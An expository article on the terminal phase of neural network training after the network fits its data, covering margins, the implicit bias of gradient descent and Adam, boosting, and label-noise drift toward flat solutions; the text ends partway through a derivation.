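# The terminal phase of training: what changes in a neural network after it fits its training data

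## Confirming that a run has entered its terminal phase

The terminal phase of training begins when a neural network classifies all, or very nearly all, of its training examples correctly. Training accuracy, the share of those examples the network gets right, then has little or no room to rise. If training continues, the training loss, a continuous quantity that training reduces, keeps falling, the weights keep changing, and performance on new data can improve or worsen. *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) named and defined the phase in a study of image classifiers. When a run reaches 100% training accuracy, whoever is running it has to decide whether more training is worth the money. The evidence on that decision applies only if the run is in the terminal phase, and the reported accuracy is not always enough to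 confirm that.

### What a classifier computes

Supervised classification uses examples with known labels to train a program to label new examples correctly. CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark, holds 60,000 small colour images in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and hold back the other 10,000 as test data, because a program could get the training images right by storing their labels.

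A deep network passes an image through many layers to produce a vector of numbers, the last-layer features. A final linear classifier multiplies this vector by a matrix of weights and adds a constant for each class, which gives each class a score called a logit. The network predicts the class with the largest logit. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials turns the logits into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the examples.

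Training is a form of gradient descent. The software computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient), then moves all the weights a short step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step uses only a small batch of examples. With batches of 128, one pass through CIFAR-10's training images, called an epoch, takes 391 steps. Papyan and colleagues ran most of their networks for 350 epochs, which is about 137,000 steps on CIFAR-10.

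### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

In classical statistics, a perfect fit to the training data is a warning sign, because a family of models flexible enough to fit anything offers no guarantee about new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that modern networks are that flexible. They replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and trained ordinary networks without changing the settings. A small version of the Inception architecture, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, again with no retuning. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant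 factor.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction uses a direction along which the n inputs land on n different positions, and sorts the inputs by position. The network has n hidden units, each of which outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it, with one threshold just below each position. The lowest input then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on. The table of unit outputs is therefore triangular with no zero on its diagonal, so one can solve for the output weights one after another. The direction uses d weights, the thresholds n and the output weights another n. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images at the cropped size used in those experiments (28 by 28 pixels, three colours), the total is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as in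 the small Inception network. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, and the evidence that gradient descent finds such weights comes from the experiments.

With the true labels, the same small Inception network also reached 100% training accuracy, and it reached 85.75% test accuracy without regularization (the usual techniques for preventing overfitting). Training accuracy was therefore the same for a useful network and a useless one. Researchers still dispute why training on real labels produces a network that generalizes so well, when the network could have fit those labels without generalizing. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the newer explanations, which credit training with a preference for simple solutions, lack the theorem that tied simplicity to generalization in the classical theory. If they are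 right, one has to measure whether a perfect fit is harmless in a given run, because theory alone cannot establish it.

### Full accuracy is not zero loss

Accuracy registers only which logit is largest. Cross-entropy also depends on by how much, and so it goes on falling after accuracy has stopped.

With two classes, let the margin m be the correct class's logit minus the other class's logit. The probability of the correct class is then 1/(1 + e^−m), and the loss is log(1 + e^−m). Its gradient with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). The example counts as correct as soon as m is above zero, but the loss keeps decreasing smoothly as m passes that point.

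| Margin m | Probability of the correct class | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

Accuracy is 100% in all four rows. From the first row to the last, the example's push on its own margin shrinks by a factor of about ten thousand but never reaches zero. *Neural Collapse*, a review by Kothapalli (2022), gives the general result that once every example is classified correctly, multiplying all the logits by an ever larger factor sends the loss towards zero. The loss stays above zero for any finite logits.

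A run that has only just reached full accuracy can therefore sit anywhere in that table, and two runs with identical accuracy curves may have very different amounts of training left. Logging the loss alongside the accuracy takes no extra work, and a low enough loss guarantees high accuracy. A misclassified example gives its correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2, or 0.693. The error rate therefore cannot exceed the mean loss divided by 0.693, and a mean cross-entropy below 0.00069 guarantees at least 99.9% accuracy. High accuracy does not guarantee a low loss, especially when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, an example can be classified correctly with a probability barely above one in a thousand, at a loss of nearly 6.9.

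### The definition and its thresholds

Papyan and colleagues define the terminal phase as beginning at the epoch where training error first reaches zero. In their measurements, they used a looser threshold of 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet, because several of the standard datasets contain inconsistent or wrong labels that sometimes prevent a network from fitting every example.

A training accuracy of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 leaves 50 images misclassified. The ImageNet runs used 600 images from each of the 1,000 classes, so 99.6% leaves 2,400. These thresholds are conventions. The processes that Papyan and colleagues were tracking, above all neural collapse (the gathering of each class's features around a single point), continued well past them, and a run at 99.85% differs little from one at 99.9%. The threshold is useful for comparing runs, and for that purpose fixing it in advance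 matters more than its exact value.

Their set-up was unusually clean, which matters for anyone borrowing the thresholds. They trained three families of network on seven image datasets without data augmentation, and removed dropout from the networks that normally use it. Their reported training accuracy was therefore the accuracy of the full network on the original training images. In most working runs, augmentation or dropout means that the reported figure is not exactly that.

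### A stable run is not yet a terminal one

Training also changes character much earlier, and it is easy to mistake one of these changes for the terminal phase. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, looked for such a change by testing how sensitive training is to a small change in the weights. For each of two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, they trained two copies on CIFAR-10 from the same starting weights and on the same sequence of batches. They changed the weights of one copy by a tiny amount (of size 10⁻⁷) at some step and compared the copies later.

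VGG-16 reached the turning point near step 2,500. When the nudge came before that step, the two copies classified many test images differently, and the loss rose sharply along the straight line between their weights. After that step, the same nudge made little difference. ResNet-20 reached its turning point sooner, between about steps 100 and 500. These results fit older findings that Zhou and colleagues summarize, including that bad data early in training can do permanent damage, while further training repairs the damage if the same data comes later.

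In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues tracked the tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of examples, how strongly a small training step on one would shift the network's output on the other. Early in training, the kernel changed quickly and without pattern. Later it kept changing, but within narrow limits, and its distance from a fixed reference point grew for a while and then stayed nearly constant. These later changes were still useful. When the researchers froze the kernel partway through and continued training with it fixed up to step 10,000, test performance was generally better the later they froze it, especially beyond step 2,000.

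None of this depends on training accuracy. With batches of 128, step 2,500 falls in the seventh epoch of a 160-epoch schedule, when a network like VGG-16 ordinarily still misclassifies many of its training images. The rapid fall in error begins in the sensitive period and continues into the stable one. The terminal phase, if the run has one, comes late in the stable period. Steady weights are therefore no evidence that the terminal phase has begun, and neither is a plateau in training error, for example at 97% accuracy. Training error often levels off at a given step size and then drops again when the schedule cuts the step size, as most image-classification schedules do once or twice (Papyan and colleagues cut theirs tenfold at a third and again at two thirds of most runs). The sensitivity results rest on two networks and one dataset, so the step counts will not carry over to other runs,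 but the order of events probably will.

### What blurs the start

Data augmentation does the most to make training accuracy hard to interpret. It alters the training images at random (cropping, flipping, changing the colours) each time the network sees them, so the logged accuracy refers to the altered copies. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet runs without other regularization, augmentation lowered the final training accuracy from 99.53% to 92.33% and raised the test accuracy from 59.80% to 72.95%. Their ImageNet network with the highest test accuracy, 77.84%, had a training accuracy of 92.18%. By the usual threshold it never came near the terminal phase, yet it did better on test images than the network that almost reached it. On CIFAR-10, the small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy both with and without random crops, so augmentation does not always prevent a run from entering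 the terminal phase.

A network with 92% accuracy on altered images may be misclassifying some of the originals too, or it may have fitted all the originals and be failing only on the harder crops. Measuring accuracy on the unaltered training set distinguishes these cases. Papyan and colleagues do not specify which accuracy their definition uses, since their runs had only one. Accuracy on the unaltered images is the natural choice for dating the start of the phase. But the network trains on the altered copies, so in a run at 100% on the originals and 95% on the copies, the training loss still drives much larger weight changes than the table of margins above would suggest. Both figures are therefore worth recording.

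Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, has a similar effect because the logged accuracy is measured while the network is impaired. Software libraries such as Keras therefore give a model separate training and testing modes. According to the Keras documentation, testing mode turns off dropout and leaves out the penalty on large weights, while the training loss includes both. That penalty can keep the displayed loss well above zero while its cross-entropy component is still falling. Keras also averages the displayed training loss over the whole epoch, during which the network keeps changing, so the figure lags behind the network's loss at the end of the epoch.

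In PyTorch, another common library, people often confuse two commands. `model.eval()` switches the model to evaluation mode, while `torch.no_grad()` only stops the software from tracking gradients. The forum thread *'model.eval()' vs 'with torch.no_grad()'* explains that only the first stops dropout and makes batch normalization, a layer that rescales its inputs, use its stored running averages instead of the current batch's statistics. A measurement that uses only `torch.no_grad()` still describes the network in training mode. Results from the two modes can differ by more than the tenth of a percentage point on which the threshold depends, particularly with small batches.

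Wrong labels delay the start of the terminal phase and sometimes prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted a varying share of CIFAR-10's labels, their networks fitted the corrupted set perfectly at every level, but took longer the more labels were wrong. Those runs had no explicit regularization. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, the AlexNet architecture failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels, and the ImageNet network's fit to random labels fell from 95.20% to 87.81%. No network can fit two identical images with different labels. If a run stalls just short of the threshold, a list of the examples it still gets wrong can help show why. If the same few hundred images appear epoch after epoch, and many are visibly mislabelled or duplicated, the run has fitted all it is going to fit, and the phase has begun for practical purposes. If the list keeps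 changing, either the network is still learning or the step size is large enough that it keeps misclassifying examples it had already fitted.

A sound check measures accuracy and cross-entropy on the unaltered training examples, using the weights from the end of an epoch, with the model in evaluation mode and no penalty terms in the loss. For a large dataset, a random sample will do, but it must contain about 3,000 examples, with no errors, to rule out a true error rate above 0.1% at 95% confidence. At large step sizes, accuracy can fall back after crossing the threshold, so it is prudent to wait until two or three successive epochs are above it and then date the start of the terminal phase from the first of them.

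### Runs that never reach it, and what to watch there

Some training has no terminal phase, and the main case is the pretraining of language models, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. When training makes a single pass over the text, the model sees each example only once, so there is no fixed set for it to finish fitting. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) adds that identical contexts occur with different continuations, so even repeated passes could not bring the error to zero. Over half of the sequences in TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, open with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. Given only those four words, a model does best to predict the comma every time, and it will be wrong about a quarter of the time. Its average loss at that position cannot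 go below about 0.56.

Strictly single-pass pretraining is becoming less typical. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes repetition over several epochs as already widespread, and Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured how long repetition keeps helping. With the amount of distinct text fixed, held-out loss was lowest at about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at about 4 for one with 2 billion. Developers who stop there do so because further passes make the model worse on new text, regardless of its accuracy on the training text. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, uses "terminal phase" more loosely for the late part of pretraining, when the model still makes many errors on the training text and the features for a given next token still vary widely with context. The shared name does not by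 itself justify applying results about image classifiers trained past full accuracy to that part of pretraining.

In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers train a pretrained model further on a small set of worked answers, often for many epochs. Each answer follows its own prompt, so contexts seldom conflict. The counterpart of training accuracy is token accuracy, the share of training tokens that the model's top prediction gets right given the correct preceding text. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured it on a fixed sample of 200 training answers and found that it rose from about 76% in one-epoch runs to 100% in 32-epoch runs. The 99.9% threshold for image classifiers is too loose for token accuracy, because the model would still get about five tokens wrong in a 5,000-token answer, and few long answers would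 be entirely correct.

In reinforcement learning, there are no labels to match. The model produces its own answers, a rule or a second model scores them, and training raises the average score. The sign of the terminal phase is reward saturation, when the training reward stops rising near its maximum. A reward that levels off at 0.6 out of 1 indicates only a stalled run. Reward saturation is a looser equivalent of full accuracy than token accuracy is, because the model samples new answers at every step and can fail on a prompt it has just solved.

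## Why the weights keep moving when every example is right

Cross-entropy never reaches zero at a finite margin, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights after the model classifies every training example correctly. The weight vector grows longer, and its direction slowly changes. In the simplest models, the length has no effect on which class the model predicts, so any later change in accuracy has to come from the change in direction, which is far slower than the fall in training loss.

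### One weight and one example

Take a model with a single weight w and a single training example whose margin equals w. Let the loss be e^−w, which is almost equal to cross-entropy once the margin is large (at a margin of 5, the two are 0.00674 and 0.00672). The gradient has size e^−w, so in the limit of very small steps the weight follows

dw/dt = e^−w.

Multiplying both sides by e^w turns the left side into the rate of change of e^w, and the right side into 1. So e^w grows by 1 per unit of time, and from a start at w = 0,

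w = log(t + 1).

The margin is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. The loss is 1/(t + 1).

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Doubling the time adds 0.69 to the margin, and extending a run by 10% adds only about 0.1, however long the run already was. A few extra epochs at the end of a long run therefore add almost nothing to the margin.

### How a linear classifier changes direction

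With several weights, a linear classifier gives an input x the score w·x (each weight times the matching input number, summed) and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign. An example with label y has margin y(w·x). A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights gives every example a positive margin. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that on any such dataset, gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size follows

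w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Its direction defines the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. Neither the starting weights nor the step size affects the limit.

The main term grows like log t while the remainder hardly grows, so for almost every dataset the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t. The loss shrinks much faster, like 1/t. Between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, the loss falls about a thousandfold while the error in direction only halves, and the error doesn't halve again until t = 10¹².

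The classifier approaches the maximum-margin separator because the examples with the smallest margins eventually dominate the gradient. If weights of length 1 give one example a margin of 1 and another a margin of 2, their gradients under exponential loss are in the ratio e^−1 to e^−2, so the first counts 2.7 times as much. If the same weights grow to length 10, the margins become 10 and 20, and the first example counts about 22,000 times as much. Late in training, nearly every update is therefore a sum of the examples nearest the boundary, and these updates eventually outweigh the initial weights. A separating weight vector built only from the nearest examples, each with a non-negative coefficient, meets the conditions that define the maximum-margin separator.

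Soudry and colleagues extended the theorem to cross-entropy with many classes. They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with momentum, a constant step size and no regularization, and found the same pattern:

| Epoch | Norm of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 10.4% |
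| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 8.9% |

The norm grew by 6.7 while the epoch count rose eightfold (50 to 400) and by 7.2 while it rose tenfold (400 to 4,000), which is close to logarithmic growth. By epoch 400 the run had passed the usual 99.9% threshold. Ten times as much training then lowered the validation error by 0.2 percentage points. That is weak evidence of a benefit, since the validation error of this one run had moved by 0.7 points in the wrong direction between epochs 100 and 200. (The validation loss more than doubled over the whole run, because longer weights make the remaining mistakes more confident.)

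### What carries over to deep networks

Many deep networks are homogeneous in their weights, which allows a similar analysis even though they are not linear in them. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. Fully connected and convolutional networks have this property if they use ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) and have no bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. For these networks, L is the number of layers. Dividing the smallest margin in the training set by the L-th power of the weight norm gives a normalized margin, which does not change when all the weights grow by the same factor.

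In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) analysed such networks from the moment the training loss, summed over all examples, drops below a threshold that ensures full accuracy (log 2 for cross-entropy). They proved that from then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, though the true normalized margin can dip briefly. For exponential loss on N examples, the smoothed version is log(1/loss) divided by the L-th power of the norm of the weights. It differs from the true normalized margin by at most log N divided by the same power, so the gap closes as the weights grow.

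The proof splits the motion of the weights into a part that lengthens them and a part that turns them. For a given rate of lengthening, the smoothed margin grows at a rate at least proportional to the square of the turning speed, so it strictly increases as long as the weights are changing direction.

Lyu and Li also showed that, if T is the sum of the step sizes since the threshold, the weight norm grows like (log T)^(1/L) and the loss falls like 1/(T (log T)^(2−2/L)). With L = 1, these are the rates for a linear classifier. By this formula, the weight norm of a ten-layer network grows by only 7% between T = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, although the unnormalized margin roughly doubles. A nearly flat weight norm is therefore poor evidence that a deep network's margins have stopped growing.

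T also depends on the step-size schedule. If the schedule cuts the step size tenfold after one third of the run and again after two thirds, the first third supplies 90% of the final T and the last third less than 1%. By this measure, epochs at the end of such a schedule barely add to the margin, and raising the step size does much more than adding epochs. Lyu and Li tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. After 10,000 epochs at a constant step size of 0.01, their convolutional networks reached a normalized margin of about 0.00018. When they instead enlarged the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. The loss in those runs fell below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. At ordinary numerical precision, rounding would have halted training long before that. Lyu and Li also found that longer training made the networks noticeably more robust, so that it took a larger change to an image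 to alter the predicted class, in both the training and test sets.

None of this shows that a deep network reaches the largest possible margin. Lyu and Li proved that any limiting direction of the weights satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem of finding the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. At a KKT point, the weights are a non-negative combination of the margin gradients of the examples with the smallest margin. In a linear classifier, only the largest-margin solution satisfies these conditions, but in a deep network other solutions can too, including ones with much smaller margins. Lyu and Li point out that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent ends at one of these. Their proof for finite steps requires a network whose output varies smoothly with its weights. For ReLU networks, their results cover only the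 limit of infinitely small steps.

Lyu and Li left open whether the direction settles or keeps moving among several limits. If it kept moving, the network's predictions could go on changing forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for homogeneous networks built from standard layers, again in the limit of infinitely small steps. They proved that the weights, rescaled to length 1, travel only a finite total distance. The direction therefore converges, and so does the normalized margin of every training example. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the margins settled in a version of AlexNet that met the conditions of the proof. The margins also settled in a standard DenseNet, which does not meet those conditions because it has biases and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it).

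*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the proofs to many networks of this second kind. The network must be nearly homogeneous, meaning that its departure from exact scaling grows more slowly than its output as the weights grow. This condition allows biases, skip connections and smooth activation functions such as GELU. The smoothed margin again rises and the direction again converges. Under one further condition on the gradients, the limit is a KKT point of the margin problem for the part of the network that dominates at large weights. The starting condition is stricter than before, because the loss must already be small relative to the departure from exact scaling. A run that has only just reached full accuracy may not yet meet it.

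Normalization layers and softmax attention do not satisfy the definition, so the theory does not cover the usual ResNet, which contains batch normalization, or the standard transformer behind today's language models. It is reasonable to expect the margin to keep growing after these architectures reach full accuracy, and experiments on similar networks support this, but the theory does not prove it.

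### Losses and weight decay that bring the weights to rest

The weights grow endlessly only when no finite weights can bring the loss to zero. Squared loss, the squared difference between the output and a target number, can usually reach zero at finite weights. Its gradient is proportional to the error, so the gradient is zero once the fit is exact. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, contrasts linear regression with more weights than examples, which has a flat set of finite solutions, with separable classification, which has none. Gradient descent from zero on such a regression problem stops at the shortest weight vector that fits the data, and after that only noise in the updates can move the weights.

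Weights can keep growing even under squared loss if the model cannot fit its targets exactly with finite weights. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) analyses a minimal attention model that must find the item matching a query and copy what follows it. The model's attention weights come from a softmax, which puts all its weight on one item only in the limit of infinite scores. Under squared loss, the model's weights therefore grow like the logarithm of training time and turn towards a maximum-margin solution. Whether weights keep growing in a given run depends on whether finite weights can reach the minimum of the loss, which the choice of loss function alone does not determine.

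Whether the weights reach the maximum-margin direction also depends on how fast the loss fades at large margins. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) proved that linear networks still reach this direction under a large family of losses that fade faster than any power of the margin, and that the result fails for heavier-tailed losses. With a loss of 1/m, where m is the margin, an example with twice the margin of another contributes a quarter as much to the gradient. This ratio stays the same however long the weights become, so the examples nearest the boundary never dominate the gradient. For linear models with exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues also showed that increasing the step size to offset the vanishing gradient improves the convergence rate from 1/log t to log(t)/√t. At t = 1,000,000, ignoring constant factors, that is a reduction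 from 0.072 to 0.014.

Weight decay gives the weights a finite resting point even under cross-entropy. In the one-weight model, decay of strength λ changes the equation to

dw/dt = e^−w − λw,

and the weight stops where e^−w = λw. With λ = 0.001, that happens at a margin of 5.25 and a loss of about 0.005. Without decay, the weight would have passed 5.25 at about t = 190. Weakening the decay tenfold moves the resting point only to 7.23. A training loss that levels off slightly above zero in a run with weight decay may therefore mark an equilibrium, at which more epochs with the same settings change little.

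With many weights, the resting point resembles a maximum-margin solution but is not one. *ImpMIA*, a 2025 paper on detecting which examples a model trained on, states that the weights at rest are a combination of the gradients of the margins with non-negative coefficients, as at a KKT point. But because the margins are finite, every example keeps some influence, including those far from the boundary. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and others that the solution approaches the maximum-margin direction as the strength of the decay goes to zero, and note that the two generally differ at any fixed strength.

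### Other optimizers favour other margins

So far the length of the weight vector has meant its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares, because gradient descent takes the steepest downhill step under that measure. *Flavors of Margin*, a 2024 paper on homogeneous networks, shows that if an optimizer always takes the steepest step under some other norm, any limiting direction is a KKT point of the margin problem in that norm. Sign descent, for example, uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. It favours a large max-norm margin, which is the smallest margin divided by the size of the largest weight (raised to the power L in a deep network).

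Most large models train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. This makes Adam similar to sign descent, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, a 2024 analysis of linear classifiers, found that it approaches the classifier with the largest max-norm margin. Earlier work had derived the largest Euclidean margin as the limit for the same optimizer. The results differ because of the stability constant ε, a tiny number (10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch) that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than ε, the divisor is practically constant, and Adam behaves like ordinary gradient descent.

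In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long Adam takes to move from the max-norm solution to the Euclidean one. With a step size that falls like 1/√t, Adam's updates start to resemble gradient descent after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε)², which is about 340 times some constant for the default ε. The classifier approaches the Euclidean solution only after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, and 1/ε is 100 million at the default. The exponent is unknown, so the theory can't be used to predict how long a particular run will take. In their experiments on eight synthetic datasets with ε as low as 10⁻¹¹, more than 83% of the gap to the Euclidean solution remained after the updates had become strongly gradient-like. In practice, a linear classifier trained with Adam usually stays near the max-norm solution.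 Fan and Szepesvári note that if it does eventually move toward the Euclidean solution, test accuracy can improve or worsen, depending on the data.

For deep networks, the results depend on the step-size schedule. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) assumed that the direction of the weights converges and that the step size falls faster than t^(1/L − 1). For ten layers (L = 10), that rate is nearly as fast as 1/t. Under these assumptions, they recovered the max-norm margin for Adam without ε. For Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales the update of each weight matrix as a whole, the relevant norm is the largest factor by which any layer's matrix can stretch a vector.

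Nine months later, in *Watch Your Step*, the same two researchers showed that the earlier result depends on that fast decay (Gronich and Vardi, 2026). They considered slower schedules, including a constant step size for networks with more than two layers. Under these schedules, the gradients shrink faster than the older, larger ones fade from Adam's running averages. The divisors therefore keep the proportions that earlier gradients gave them, and Adam ends up favouring a Euclidean margin in which each weight counts according to the history of that run. For deep linear networks, they proved that no convex measure of weight size, and so no ordinary norm, describes the outcome of all runs. Two runs on the same data can approach different classifiers just because they started from different weights.

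In the same analysis, the loss under Adam with these schedules falls exponentially, rather than roughly like 1/t as it does under gradient descent. The rate is set by β₂, which controls how quickly Adam discounts past squared gradients. At the common value of 0.999, the loss would halve about every 1,400 steps, almost regardless of the step size. The analysis leaves out ε, so in practice this can last only until the gradients become comparable to ε. A very low training loss under Adam therefore doesn't indicate how far the direction of the weights has converged.

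Batch size can affect the limit Adam reaches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, a 2025 paper, constructs datasets on which Adam with one example per step reaches the Euclidean solution, while full-batch Adam would reach the max-norm one. The limit also differs for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay built in. According to a 2024 result of Xie and Li that Gronich and Vardi summarize, AdamW can settle only at stationary points of the loss under a cap on the size of the largest weight.

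### The same question in boosting

In the 1990s, researchers first saw test accuracy improve after a perfect fit to the training data. They were using AdaBoost, which involves no neural network and builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple rules. Each round gives more weight to the training examples that the current vote handles badly, then adds a rule that does well on the reweighted examples. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) lists four sets of experiments in which the test error kept falling for many rounds after the training error reached zero. This was puzzling because each round makes the classifier more complicated.

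Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) proposed in *Boosting the Margin* that the extra rounds widen the margins. In a vote, an example's margin is the share of the vote for the correct label minus the largest share for a wrong one. They proved a bound on the test error with two parts. The first is the fraction of training examples whose margin is below a chosen level. The second depends on the complexity of the individual rules and shrinks with more training data or a higher chosen level. The number of rules does not appear in the bound, so adding rules can improve it as long as the margins widen.

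AdaBoost is closely linked to the terminal phase. As Soudry and colleagues explain, it amounts to reducing an exponential loss by adjusting one coefficient at a time. With small enough steps, it converges to the largest margin relative to the sum of the absolute coefficients, just as gradient descent converges to the largest margin relative to the Euclidean length of the weights. *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008) reports a controlled experiment in which AdaBoost was steered towards different preset margins over 3,000 rounds. Test error was lower where the margin was larger, which supports the idea that margins matter.

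The statistician Leo Breiman raised the main objection. If margins explain AdaBoost's success, an algorithm that produces larger margins should do better. In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999), Breiman compared AdaBoost with an algorithm he had devised to maximize the smallest margin, using decision trees of a fixed size as the simple rules. His algorithm produced uniformly higher margins but was less accurate. Grove and Schuurmans had also reported in 1998 that directly maximizing the smallest margin did not tend to reduce test error.

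Defenders of the explanation replied that the smallest margin is the wrong measure, because it can depend on a single unusual example and an algorithm can raise it while lowering others. Reyzin and Schapire argued in 2006 that the whole distribution of margins matters, and Gao and Zhou (2010), in *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting*, proved a bound that uses the average margin and its variance. This reply answers the objection about the smallest margin, but it does not fully answer Breiman, whose margins were higher throughout the distribution. The bounds are also loose. *On the Convergence Properties of Optimal AdaBoost* (2012) points out that they allow the test error to fluctuate wildly and do not explain why it settles down.

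The theorems about neural networks concern the smallest normalized margin, the same quantity that Breiman's algorithm increased while losing accuracy. A rising normalized margin late in a run is therefore evidence that training is still changing the classifier and a reason to keep measuring its error on new data, but not a substitute for that measurement.

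## How noise and step size choose among solutions that fit equally well

Under squared loss, gradient descent without noise stops at the first exact fit it reaches. A large network has many other exact fits nearby, and their accuracy on new data can differ. Random noise in the updates can move the weights from one fit to another even though the average gradient is zero, and a large step size prevents gradient descent from settling at some fits.

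### A valley of perfect solutions

To fit n training examples exactly, the D weights of a network with one output must satisfy n equations, one per example. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, note that if the output's gradients at the n examples are linearly independent, the solutions form a smooth surface of dimension D − n. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the weights would then be able to move in 950,000 independent directions without changing any training prediction.

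The smallest example has two weights, u and v, an output f = uv, a target of 1 and the loss (uv − 1)²/2. Every point on the curve uv = 1 fits perfectly. On that curve, the loss's matrix of second derivatives has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²). Its determinant is zero, so the eigenvalue for the direction along the curve is zero, and the eigenvalue for the direction across it equals the trace, u² + v². The trace is 16.06 at (4, 0.25) and 2 at (1, 1), so the loss rises more steeply on either side of the curve near the first point than near the second.

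### Deriving the drift

Now add label noise: at each step, replace the target by 1 + ε, where ε is +σ or −σ with equal probability. On the curve the average gradient is still zero. Let η be the step size and r = uv − 1 − ε the error at a given step. Gradient descent subtracts ηrv from u and ηru from v. Squaring the new weights and taking the difference gives

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (u² − v²).

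Noise shrinks the imbalance between the weights whether it makes the error r positive or negative. For positive weights on the curve, the imbalance is zero only at (1, 1), the flattest solution. Without noise, r goes to zero and the shrinking stops. With noise, r² averages about σ², so the imbalance falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/(η²σ²) steps. For η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, that is 40,000 steps. Starting from (4, 0.25), the trace falls to about 6 after 40,000 steps and about 3 after 80,000. Reaching the curve from nearby takes only tens of steps.

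Larger networks have no such simple identity, but the drift arises in the same way. In one direction across the valley, let s be the curvature and Δ the distance from the floor. At each step, label noise adds a random kick of variance η²σ²s, and the gradient across the valley multiplies Δ by 1 − ηs. For small steps, the two effects balance when Δ² averages ησ²/2, for any s. The loss at distance Δ is sΔ²/2, so if s changes along the valley, the loss also has a slope along the valley, which averages ησ²/4 times the rate of change of s. This slope has the same sign on both sides of the floor because it depends on Δ², so its effect accumulates. Each step moves the weights towards smaller s by an average of η²σ²/4 times the rate of change of s.

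Li and colleagues turned this into a limiting equation. As η goes to zero, with time t counted in units of 1/η² steps, the weights Y follow

dY/dt = −(σ²/4) × P ∇(trace of the second-derivative matrix),

where P keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the set of solutions. For f = uv, the equation gives the same rate of decay as the identity above.

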